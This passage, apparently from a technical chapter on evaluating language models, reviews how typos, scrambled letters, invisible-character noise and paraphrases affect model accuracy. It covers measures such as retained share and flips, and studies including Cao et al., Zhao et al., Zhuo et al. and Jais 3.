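*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) shows how hard it is to avoid this problem entirely. Mistral and Qwen each answered paraphrases written by the other, so that neither got questions in its own style. On an easy science test, Mistral lost 10 points and Qwen lost 6. Mistral may be more fragile, or Qwen may have written worse paraphrases. Navarro Carranza suggests a fixed set of high-quality paraphrases as a remedy.

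The same study used the original question in place of any paraphrase that failed three retries. This keeps the number of items constant but understates the loss. If a tenth of the "altered" items are unaltered, a true loss of 10 points is measured as about 9. Dropping both versions of those items avoids this problem, but the remaining items may no longer be typical.

The instructions and answer options should normally stay the same, so that only the question changes. Scoring also needs care, because a failed answer can be weak evidence of whether the model understood the task. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming tasks, models copied the broken words into their code and the programs failed to run, even where the logic was sound.

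### The retained share

A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well a model would do by guessing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, use the *retained share*, R, which is the percentage of a model's above-chance score that is left after a perturbation:

R = 100 × (altered score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

Suppose a model gets 85% of four-option questions right in their clean form and 70% in their altered form. Guessing would get 25%, so R = 100 × (70 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 75. The model has kept three quarters of its advantage over guessing. An R of 100 means no loss, and an R of 0 means the model does no better than guessing.

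How two models rank can depend on the measure used. A weaker model that falls from 45% to 35% loses only 10 points, but its R is 50, so it has kept a smaller share of its above-chance score than the stronger model. R becomes unreliable when the clean score is close to chance. A model that falls from 29% to 27% also has an R of 50, but on a 200-question test that is a loss of only four correct answers. Testers should therefore report the clean and altered scores alongside R.

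### Flips

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Here are possible results for 100 questions:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 74 | 6 |
| Clean version wrong | 6 | 14 |

The model scores 80% on both versions, so R is 100. But six right answers have become wrong and six wrong ones have become right. These changes are called *flips*, and an average cannot show them. In *perturber* (2026), swapping in easily confused words barely changed each model's accuracy but altered around fifty answers.

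McNemar's test, which Zhou and colleagues use, checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. It ignores items whose result stayed the same. With 12 losses and 2 gains, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. With six of each, the test finds no net loss even though 12 results changed, so the tester should report both counts.

The definition of a flip also matters. Faghih and colleagues scored each answer as right, wrong or not attempted, then compared the result for each original question with the most common result across its paraphrases. For one small Qwen model, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 16.9% whichever result was used, but the two results differed on 23.1% of questions. On another test, SimpleQA, the same model was right only about 1% of the time, yet its results differed on 21.8% of questions.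 Nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which is less serious than losing a right answer.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) altered French questions and found that right answers turned wrong most often when the model had given its top two options similar probabilities. Some of these changes therefore show that the original answer was close to a guess, not that the new wording was hard to understand.

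### Consistency and the worst case

A user may want to know whether all ten wordings of a question would get a correct answer. If a model has an independent 95% chance of being right on each wording, it gets all ten right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In practice, the results are rarely independent. If the same 5% of questions failed in every wording, the model would get all ten wordings right for the other 95%. The average score is 95% in both cases, so only the item-by-item results can distinguish them.

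Faghih and colleagues report the average score along with a stricter one, the share of questions a model gets right in every version, and a looser one, the share it gets right in at least one version. They treat the looser score as an estimate of the knowledge the model contains but cannot always retrieve. On multiple-choice tests, that estimate would be far too high, because someone guessing independently among four options would get at least one of ten versions right 94% of the time. Their questions mostly call for free answers, where lucky guesses are rarer.

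Researchers can also measure agreement without an answer key. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a question receive the same answer. If eight of ten versions get "May" and two get "July", the probability is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 64%. Like any measure of invariance, this figure needs an accuracy score beside it.

For high-stakes uses, the worst results may matter more than the average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (*The Illusion of Robustness*, 2026) placed meaningless text before questions and measured the average fall in accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of them. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on the benchmark MMLU-Pro did not change, but its accuracy on that tenth fell by 19.7 points, corrected for random variation. Zhou and colleagues apply a worst-case rule to safety, counting a request as a failure if any of its versions gets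 a harmful answer.

### When a model drifts towards one answer

Altered text can push a model towards one answer label, such as "yes", whatever the question. Accuracy then falls even if the model can still tell the questions apart. *Centring* corrects for this by subtracting each label's average score across all the items before choosing the highest. Suppose a model gives these scores to four altered questions:

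| Right answer | Score for yes | Score for no | Raw choice | Centred yes | Centred no | Centred choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | +0.15 | −0.15 | Yes |
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | +0.05 | −0.05 | Yes |
| No | 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes | −0.05 | +0.05 | No |
| No | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes | −0.15 | +0.15 | No |

The average is 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no". The raw choices are right half the time, no better than guessing, which looks like a complete loss of comprehension. After centring, all four choices are right. The model still scored "yes" higher when it was the correct answer, but a general bias towards "yes" hid this in the raw choices.

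The effect can be large. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from a standard test of inference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items, up from 52%. Its R was 22 on raw accuracy and 49 after centring.

Centring works best when the right answers are evenly spread. If all four right answers in the table were "yes", the raw choices would be perfect and centring would spoil two of them. The tester should also centre the clean scores to keep the comparison fair. Some providers don't release answer scores, but the tester can still report how often each label appears. Raw accuracy is also worth reporting, because users get the raw answers.

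### Separating wording from random variation

Language models often choose their next token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the wording, running the original and altered versions once each will give one right and one wrong answer on about 18% of items (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who never repeated the original prompt would wrongly attribute all of these differences to the wording.

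Setting the *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the problem but may not remove it. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), repeated runs at temperature zero gave the same outcome label 96.7% of the time in one comparison and 93.3% in another. Zhou and colleagues saw no new unsafe results when they repeated 370 requests on two models, although the text of the replies usually changed. Variation depends on the model and task, so each study has to measure its own. Romanou and colleagues ran each item only once per condition, so they treat their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound.

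Bellibatlu and colleagues send each item four times, twice in each wording. If a model's answers match 96% of the time on the same wording and 90% of the time across wordings, rewording lowers agreement by 6 points. This subtraction fails for very noisy models. If a model answers yes or no at random, its answers match half the time in either comparison, so the difference is zero and the model looks perfectly robust. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results where agreement on the identical prompt is below 90%.

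Measures that ignore the direction of a change, or pick out the worst cases, need a further correction, because random variation alone makes them positive. Zhang and colleagues ran each clean question 20 times, then repeatedly drew two sets of results from those runs, labelling one "clean" and the other "altered". Any difference between the two sets had to be noise, so they subtracted its average size from the measured effect.

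*Compared to What?* (2026) adds a second baseline, a harmless paraphrase. Some changes to medical questions affected the answers more than repeating the prompt did, but no more than ordinary rewording. To show that slang in particular harms answers, a tester therefore has to show that it harms them more than a plain paraphrase of the same question does.

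## Typos and scrambled letters: how well models cope and by what means

People can often read misspelled text, which is one reason a model that does the same seems to understand. In the early 2000s a message spread online, itself written in jumbled words, claiming that researchers at Cambridge University had shown that letter order doesn't matter for reading. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, point out that the message was a hoax. They then recorded people's eye movements as they read sentences such as "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help" to measure how jumbled letters affected reading.

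The blog post *jumbled letters* gives the reading speeds from the experiment:

| Where the letters were jumbled | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 255 | – |
| Middle of the word | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | 163 | 36% |

In *Reading without spaces*, a later study of letter order, readers took longer because their eyes rested longer on the words and they more often looked at a word again or went back to earlier text. White, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Eye movements when reading transposed text*, found that swaps at the outer edge of a word ("rpoblem", "problme") disrupted reading more than swaps further in ("porblem", "probelm"), and that swaps of the first two letters disrupted it most.

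The participants in the 2006 experiment still did well on questions about what they had read, so moderate jumbling mainly slows people down. Tests of language models usually record only whether the answer is right, and would have missed most of the effect on these readers. A model that stays accurate despite a few typos has therefore matched people on the measure that typos affect least.

### Fully scrambled words

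GPT-4 could cope with scrambled words that most people would have to solve like anagrams. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) tested models on scrambled news sentences, such as one about a golfer that began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". The models had to restore the sentence in one task and, in another, answer a multiple-choice question using the scrambled sentence as evidence. The news dated from March to August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have seen it in training.

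Cao and colleagues scored restoration by counting the single-letter edits that separate the original text from the scrambled text and from the model's version. A recovery rate of 100% means a perfect restoration, 0% means the model's version was as far from the original as the scramble was, and a negative rate means it was further away.

For the questions, they used a measure much like the retained share R, but with a better baseline than guessing. They replaced the letters of the evidence with random ones and measured how often each model still picked the right option. GPT-4 did so 62% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. It scored 93% with full scrambling and 98% on clean text. It therefore kept 88% of its advantage over the 62% baseline, which is a fairer figure than the 94% it kept over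 guessing.

| Model | Recovery, first and last letters kept | Recovery, all letters scrambled | Share of question score kept, all letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 96% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 78% | 66% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82% | 19% | 58% |
| Falcon-180b | 83% | below 0% | 28% |
| Llama-2-70b | 71% | below 0% | 34% |

All five models did fairly well when the first and last letters stayed in place, but their performance diverged when all the letters were scrambled. As in the eye-tracking work, the first letter had a larger effect on performance than the last.

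The scores in the last two columns do not fall at the same rate. The model text-davinci-003 could barely restore a fully scrambled sentence, yet it kept more than half of its question score. One explanation is that it understood more than it could write down. A more mundane one is that the questions often needed only a word or two of the evidence. A reader who is asked which golfer won the Masters can pick "Jon Rahm" after recognising only that name in "oJn amRh".

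Cao and colleagues also tested five-option algebra word problems, which are harder to answer from one recognised word. Scrambling every word of the question, but not the numerals, lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 52.8% to 29.9%. GPT-4 kept 94% of its advantage over the 20% expected from guessing, while GPT-3.5-turbo kept 30%. GPT-4's drop may not be real, since its score on unscrambled questions varied between 67% and 72% depending only on how scrambled the worked examples in the prompt were. In one published reply, GPT-4 first wrote out the unscrambled question and then solved it.

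All these models are old now, so their exact scores matter less than the difference between them. Fully scrambled algebra must be extremely rare in training text, yet GPT-4 handled it and its immediate predecessor did not. Cao and colleagues could not say why, but they suggest that GPT-4's training may have included text with many errors, or that the ability may appear with scale. OpenAI has not released the information needed to decide between these explanations.

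### Ordinary typos across tasks and languages

Users make milder errors than these, and MulTypo, the program that imitates human typing, allows a more realistic test. Zhao and colleagues used it on 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The tests covered up to 12 languages and five tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, exam questions, school mathematics and translation. The researchers added typos to the test items but not to the instructions. A rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words.

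Scores fell as the typo rate rose in every model family. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models' reading comprehension scores dropped from over 50% to about 45%, while their sentence-inference scores hardly changed. Their school mathematics scores fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a 70% typo rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring reasoning are the most vulnerable and that sentence inference is comparatively robust.

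That conclusion depends on counting raw points. Guessing gets a third of the inference items right, because there are three possible answers, but almost none of the mathematics problems, which require a number. Zhao and colleagues give detailed scores for one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. The last column below applies the retained-share formula to these scores, using the 10% rate in place of clean text.

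| Task | 10% typos | 70% typos | Points lost | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 55.8 | 43.2 | 12.6 | 44% |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 61.9 | 14.7 | 71% |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 31.3 | 12.2 | 34% |
| School mathematics | 53.8 | 38.8 | 15.0 | 72% |

Mathematics loses the most points, but it also keeps the largest share of what the model could do without typos, while the supposedly robust inference task loses more than half. These results come from one small model and the pattern may differ in others, but they are enough to make the ranking of tasks doubtful. Mathematics problems may even have an advantage, since MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged and a reader can guess much of a problem from its numbers.

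A larger model is usually more robust, though Zhao and colleagues found no size at which the loss disappeared. At the 10% rate, the relative fall in the average score was as follows:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

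Size made no clear difference in the Qwen family. Part of a small model's score comes from guessing, and typos can't lower that part, so the larger models' true advantage is probably bigger than measured. The largest model tested is still small by current standards, so the results provide little evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

Solved examples in the prompt and instruction tuning also raise scores, but neither made models more robust to typos. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts with zero, one, three or five examples. For Gemma and Qwen, performance rose with up to three examples, but the gap between clean and misspelled items stayed nearly the same. Instruction tuning improved scores on clean items but left the models as sensitive to typos as before, and sometimes more so. They suspect that tuning methods favour clean prompts.

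The differences between languages fit both pattern coverage and comprehension. At the 10% rate, the Gemma models lost nothing in English and less than 3% in German and French, but about 10% in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. Pattern coverage could explain this gap, because the models have seen far more English than Bengali, and therefore far more misspelled English. Russian fits that explanation less well, because Gemma lost 11.9% and OLMo 15.8% there although Russian is plentiful in training data. Comprehension could also explain the gap, because it too improves with exposure to a language. A person who has read little Bengali would also struggle with misspelled Bengali.

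### When typos seem to help

In a small test of Anthropic's Claude models, experimenters added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, at rates of up to 16%. Most models were largely unaffected at rates up to about 3%, which the experimenters estimated to be the ordinary human rate. At 16%, Claude Opus's accuracy had dropped by 9%, but surprisingly, the accuracy of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, had risen by 22%.

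Haiku's replies became shorter as the typos increased, which counts against the first guess that difficult text made it work harder, just as hard-to-read fonts are said to make students work harder. The rise in scores appeared in two versions of Haiku and in none of the small models from other companies. On two other benchmarks, typos lowered Haiku's scores as usual.

Haiku's score rose with more typos because of the scoring program. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and the program graded only the last one. With more typos, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about a fifth of cases, so the program graded the relevant code more often. The rise disappeared once the experimenters graded every block. Changing the scoring program alone raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a larger effect than any typo had.

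The typos had changed the format of Haiku's answers but not its ability to program. A scoring fault like this could just as easily produce a false drop in scores, which testers would not think to investigate because they expect typos to lower scores.

### Broken words and added noise

Accuracy alone cannot show how a model gets from misspelled text to an answer. A typo breaks familiar tokens into unfamiliar pieces and also puts wrong or misplaced letters among the right ones. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*.

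Zhuo and colleagues were looking for a way to prevent cheating in online exams. They inserted invisible characters after every visible character of a question, so that a person reading the screen sees nothing unusual but a model given the copied text receives letters separated by noise. With one inserted character per letter, the word "the" becomes six tokens, three for the letters and three for the invisible characters. They tested one, two or three inserted characters per letter on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the table, "Thinking" marks a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers.

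| Model | Clean | One per letter | Two per letter | Three per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

The five models score almost identically on clean problems but can perform very differently under noise. In one noisy condition, DeepSeek-Reasoner solved seven problems in ten, while Qwen3-30B solved about one in fifty.

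Zhuo and colleagues isolated the effect of broken tokens by giving models the same problems with each letter as its own token and no noise. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4%, compared with 43.4% when one invisible character followed each letter. Splitting the words therefore accounts for fewer than 3 of the 51 points lost, and the invisible characters account for nearly all the rest.

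Smaller models depended much more on whole words. Qwen3-1.7B dropped from 85.3% to 58.6% when it received single letters, and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.9% to 24.0%. The much larger Llama3.1-70B dropped from 93.6% to 88.3%. The models' written reasoning contained no comments on the odd input and no attempts to put the tokens back together.

Models almost never see ordinary text split into single letters, so the larger models cannot be relying on memorized letter sequences for every word in every problem. They have evidently learned spelling in a form that works on new input. The use of GSM8K weakens the test, however, because the benchmark has been public since 2021 and the models may have been trained on its problems. A model that recognizes a few words and numbers from a familiar problem can rely less on the rest of the text.

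### Cleaning up on the page or inside the model

A model can handle noisy text by writing out a clean copy and answering from it, as GPT-4 did with the scrambled algebra. Zhuo and colleagues call this explicit clean-up. In implicit clean-up, the model recovers the words internally before writing anything.

They sorted the replies of Qwen3-30B, in its non-thinking mode with one inserted character per letter, by whether the reply contained a clean copy of the problem:

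| Clean copy in the reply | Share of replies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct copy | 22.4% | 93% |
| Faulty copy | 44.9% | 28% |
| No copy | 32.7% | 33% |

When the model wrote a correct copy of the problem, it was right 93% of the time, almost as often as on clean problems, so most of its failures seem to come from misreading the question. But problems that are easy to copy may also be easy to solve, so Zhuo and colleagues told the model to remove the meaningless characters first. Accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, and one worked example of a clean-up raised it to 78.8%. Llama3.1-70B rarely attempted a copy on its own and got only 10.0% right. With the worked example, it wrote a copy every time and got 50.8% right.

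Such a large gain from one example means the low scores understated what the models could do. It also supports the earlier advice to check reading separately from answering. A tester who saw only the 10.0% might have concluded that Llama could not understand noisy text, when much of the problem was that it did not use the obvious method.

Models must still sometimes clean up the text implicitly, because a third of the replies without a written copy were correct, and the answers to these problems are whole numbers that a model would seldom guess. Zhuo and colleagues offer several observations against the natural hypothesis that a model produces the written copy by applying a rule, skipping every second character and copying the rest.

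- The copy appears in whole-word tokens, such as "the", and not letter by letter. This holds even when the worked example spells its clean copy out in single letters.
- Irrelevant background text before the problem makes noise much more harmful. The longest such passage lowered accuracy on clean problems from 94.1% to 93.2%, but with one inserted character per letter it lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%.
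- Variety in the noise matters. At the heaviest level, Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when every inserted character was the same and only about 2% when the experimenters drew from 256 different ones.

A program that skipped characters at fixed intervals would perform equally well regardless of length or the variety of the noise. The point about whole-word tokens is weaker evidence, since training makes a model write in ordinary tokens however it worked out the words. A model that followed the rule but kept losing its place could also do worse as length increased. The effect of variety is harder to explain away, because identical noise and varied noise occupy the same positions.

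Zhuo and colleagues also looked inside the models. Some *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token's position to another, attended mostly to the real letters rather than the noise. The internal states for clean and noisy versions of a problem were fairly similar through most of the network, but became less similar as the amount of noisy text grew. This suggests that the models filter out short, regular noise well, and that the filtering gradually worsens as noisy text accumulates.

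### Putting a word back together

An experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, found that one attention head in the first layer helps the model interpret misspelled words by carrying information between tokens of the same word. When the experimenter asked for the meaning of "comptuer", the model answered that it means a computer, a machine that can do calculations. With that head switched off, it answered that the word is a verb meaning "to be a part of something". Switching off the head had no noticeable effect on correctly spelled text.

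The tokenizer also splits rare but correctly spelled words into several pieces, so the head probably exists to assemble those words, and it also helps with typos. The systematic part of the experiment tested one small model on one kind of error, a swap of the first two letters, with almost no surrounding text. Other heads may take over when there is more context.

People rely first on a word's form and turn to the surrounding sentence when the form is not enough. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do the same. They scrambled long words inside sentences but kept the first and last letters in place, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. They separately varied how much of the word they scrambled and how many of the other words in the sentence they replaced with blanks.

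To see whether the model had recovered the word, they compared its internal state at the last fragment of the scrambled word with its state at the intact word. The measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x and y are the lists of values that make up the two internal states. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Wang and colleagues confirmed that when similarity fell, the model's predictions of the following text also moved away from those for the intact sentence.

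In three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, similarity started near zero and rose from layer to layer. By the final layer it was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were out of order, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. The models rebuilt the word almost as well when all the other words were blanked out, and they did not rely more on context when the scrambling was severe. Certain attention heads concentrated on the pieces of the word, and more of them became active as the scrambling increased.

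Wang and colleagues conclude that models depend on word form in a fixed way, whereas people adapt. That conclusion is stronger than their design supports. Every test word had at least ten letters, and few words that long can be rearranged into another word, so context could add little. Llama models also process text from left to right, so the words after the scrambled one could not affect the state they measured. Short words such as "form" and "from" would be a fairer test of whether models use context when they need it.

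The result is somewhat disappointing as evidence of comprehension. Rebuilding "relationship" from its letters, with or without a sentence around it, is spelling correction, which requires knowing the word but not understanding the sentence.

### How little information scrambling removes

Spelling correction may also be easier than it looks. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) measured how often a scrambled English word could be more than one word. They alphabetized the inner letters of all 1,094,782 distinct word forms in the British National Corpus, a large sample of British English. "Except" and "expect" both become "ecepxt", so a reader who ignored the order of the inner letters could not tell them apart. Only 1,372 forms, or about 0.12%, match another form in this way.

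That percentage counts each distinct form once, however rare it is, and the colliding forms include very common words such as "from", "there" and "three". Sperduti and Moreo report that the colliding forms occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total. The corpus holds roughly 100 million words, so only around 2.5% of running text is ambiguous. When the first and last letters may move as well, 13,904 forms collide, with an average of 2,567 occurrences each, which is more than a third of running text. Full scrambling is therefore a much harder test than scrambling only the inner letters, which fits how it separated GPT-4 from the other models of 2023.

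Context resolves most of the ambiguity. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out each colliding word in its original, correctly spelled sentence and used BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict which candidate was more likely. It chose the right one 96.58% of the time when only inner letters could move and 97.01% of the time when all letters could. It did badly on a few pairs, such as "spectre" and "sceptre" (39.1%), which appear in similar sentences. A program that always chose the more common word of each pair might also score well, but Sperduti and Moreo do not report its score.

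Given these numbers, a simple program could unscramble jumbled text without understanding it. The program keeps the first and last letters of each word, sorts the rest and looks up the result in a list. For about 97.5% of running words, it finds a single match. For the others, it picks the candidate that most often appears near the neighbouring words. A competent programmer could write it in an afternoon, and its output would be nearly clean text.

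Sperduti and Moreo trained small versions of BERT on text in which every longer word had its letters sorted. After the same amount of training, the model given normal Wikipedia text averaged 71.2 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and the model given words with sorted inner letters averaged 67.5. Four times as much training brought the second model to 70.9. A third model, given words with all their letters sorted, stayed at about 69.4 however long it was trained.

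Neither of the sorted models had much chance to learn normal spelling, but both did nearly as well as the model that had. Sorting always turns a given word into the same string, so the models learned a slightly ambiguous alternative spelling of English and didn't need to cope with varied errors. The result still shows how little most of these tasks depend on letter order. The exception was a test of whether sentences are grammatical, on which the sorted models scored about half as well as the normal one or worse, though all three did poorly.

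### Teaching robustness directly

If models learn to cope with errors partly through exposure, training them on errors should help. Cao and colleagues tested this by further training Llama-2-13b on plain-English Wikipedia articles, with 30% of the longer words scrambled in 60% of the samples. Afterwards, it restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon-180b, which has about fourteen times as many parameters. The same training on clean articles brought little improvement, so the benefit came from the scrambling.

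A milder version of the training only swapped neighbouring letters, to imitate natural typos. It worked about as well as training on full scrambling when the test words were scrambled but kept their first and last letters. Practice on one kind of error can therefore carry over to another, which would not happen if the model had only memorised particular misspellings. The training did not teach the model to answer questions, and there is no reason to think it improved the model's understanding of the world.

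Developers now deliberately train models on such data. *Jais 3* (2026) documents a family of six Arabic-centred models, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi and its partners. When native speakers gave an earlier Jais model altered questions, it interpreted them correctly almost every time. The exceptions were errors that produced another real word. In a question about the physical benefits of *al-siyām* (fasting), changing one letter produced *al-sayyād* (the hunter), and the model explained the benefits of hunting.

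A spelling checker would make the same mistake, since nothing in the question is misspelled. To notice the error, a reader has to see that a question about the bodily benefits of "the hunter" is odd and that a very similar word would make it sensible. Real-word errors therefore test comprehension better than typos that produce non-words. But careful testers tend to filter them out, because the altered text may no longer have the same right answer.

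For the new models, the developers had native speakers write 1,392 prompts. Of these, 893 contained misspellings, mixed dialect, words run together or false premises, and the other 499 posed moral or practical dilemmas. A language model wrote five variants of each prompt, and three other models checked whether the answers addressed the intended question. The 5,131 examples that remained made up 0.007% of the tokens in the instruction-tuning stage.

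The developers built a second set of 10,000 prompts, with two responses each, for misspellings that have more than one plausible correction. One prompt asks for a comparison between Riyadh and "Duba", which may be a typo for Dubai or may mean the Saudi city of Duba. The example answers assume the most likely reading when that is safe and ask the user when a wrong guess could make the answer useless. The developers left this set out of the final training because the finished model no longer showed the weakness.

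*Jais 3* reports no before-and-after measurement for either set, so it is unknown how much the misspelling data contributed. Even so, training a model on altered questions of a certain kind makes it more likely to pass tests of that kind even if it does not comprehend them. A pass is then weaker evidence of comprehension, because the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. A tester who cannot see the training data should allow for the possibility of such training.

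The "Duba" prompts also show why perfect robustness is the wrong goal. A perfectly invariant model would always treat "Duba" as "Dubai" and would sometimes be wrong. A wrong guess matters little if the user wants a general remark about Gulf cities, but it matters a lot if they are about to book a flight. To decide whether to ask what the user meant, a model has to consider both readings and judge what follows from each. A lookup of common misspellings would not do that, so a suitable question is better evidence of comprehension than a silent correction.

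### Recovering the words and understanding them

Some of these results are evidence against the simplest form of pattern coverage, in which a model has stored common misspellings next to their meanings. Storage can't explain GPT-4's performance on fully scrambled algebra or the larger Qwen models' ability to read text one letter at a time, because such inputs are too rare and varied. Qwen3-30B's correct answers to noisy problems, given without writing a clean copy, are further evidence against storage. These results support comprehension to the extent that they show the models have learned something general, but the general ability they show most directly is knowledge of spelling.

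Other results favour coverage, the explanation that models cope better with kinds of damage that are familiar from training. Models handle realistic typos much better than random ones at the same rate, although the random ones are no more ambiguous in principle. Qwen3-30B fails when the noise is varied but not when it is uniform. After brief training on scrambled text, a mediocre model can beat one many times its size.

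Most of the everyday findings could reflect either better reading or a larger store of patterns. Misspellings reduce performance less in larger models than in smaller ones, and less in English than in Bengali. Models can also reconstruct long words from their letters.

Typo tests provide limited evidence of comprehension because a model can undo the typos. Once it has recovered "before" from "befroe", it has the original wording to work with, and Qwen3-30B's 93% success rate after a correct copy suggests that it then does about as well as it would have on clean text. Passing such a test is therefore about as much evidence of comprehension as answering the clean question correctly, though it also shows that the model can correct spelling. If the model answered the clean question correctly because the wording was familiar, it can rely on that familiarity again after repairing the typos.

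## Paraphrase: testing whether a model depends on familiar wording

A model can recover the original wording of a misspelled question by correcting "befroe" to "before", but no spelling rule turns "June follows which month?" into "Which month comes before June?" Testers therefore use paraphrases to check whether contamination explains a model's score on a published test.

### What the test has to compare

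If a model's score depends on remembering questions, rewording should lower it more for questions that appeared in the training data than for new ones. A drop in the overall score alone does not show this, because a paraphrase can be harder than the original for any reader, or it can be faulty and ask something else. New questions provide a baseline because the model cannot remember them, so any drop in its score when a tester rewords them must have another cause.

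memory effect = fall on seen questions − fall on new questions

Suppose paraphrasing lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 78% on questions it saw in training, and from 80% to 74% on new ones. The model loses 12 points on the seen questions and 6 on the new ones, so remembered wording explains about 6 of the 12. A tester who had only the seen questions might have attributed all 12 points to memory. This estimate is valid only if the paraphrases in both sets are equally good and make the questions harder to the same degree.

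This comparison can miss some memorisation because testers often reword the question but keep the answer options. A model that had memorised a quiz item with the options April, May, July and August might recognise the options and pick May without using the question.

### School science questions

In the 2025 study, Mistral and Qwen, which each have about 7 billion parameters, answered each other's paraphrases of questions from ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. The accuracy figures below are from Navarro Carranza. The last column gives the result of the retained-share formula, using 25% as the accuracy expected from guessing.

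| Model and question set | Original | Paraphrased | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% | 91% |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% | 91% |
| Mistral, ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% | 83% |
| Mistral, ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% | 88% |

Each row covers about 300 questions, so a fall of 6 points means a net loss of about 18 correct answers. Some wrong answers also became right, though fewer than changed from right to wrong.

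Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have memorised some of the questions, but did not check whether ARC was in their training data and had no new questions for comparison. The answer options also stayed the same.

Faulty paraphrases could explain much of the loss. The automatic checks required a paraphrase to differ from the original and to be at least 60% as long, but they did not test its meaning. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had gained or lost information. Faults in about 9% of the paraphrases would be enough to produce the whole 6-point fall on ARC-Easy, if each one left Qwen guessing and so lowered its accuracy on that item from 90% to 25%. The study shows that rewording lowered the accuracy of two small models somewhat, but it can't identify the cause.

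### Exam questions and their presence on the web

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to connect the loss to exposure. They took about 100 questions from six subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and had GPT-4o write a paraphrase and an *indirect* version of each. The indirect version describes the key people or things instead of naming them. For example, the June question might become "Which month comes before the one named after the goddess Juno?"

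| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Llama and Qwen each lost more than 13 points on the paraphrases, a substantial fall for large models. Two of the other rows look wrong.

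DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely better than guessing, although DeepSeek reported about 91% on the full test. Reddy M and Karmakar propose that the model has stored the gist of MMLU without its wording. A fault in collecting the answers seems more likely. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, so a length limit could easily cut off the answer, or a strict scoring program could miss it. In a separate task, the models had to supply a word missing from each question. DeepSeek-R1 got none of 513 exactly right, while the other five models got at least half.

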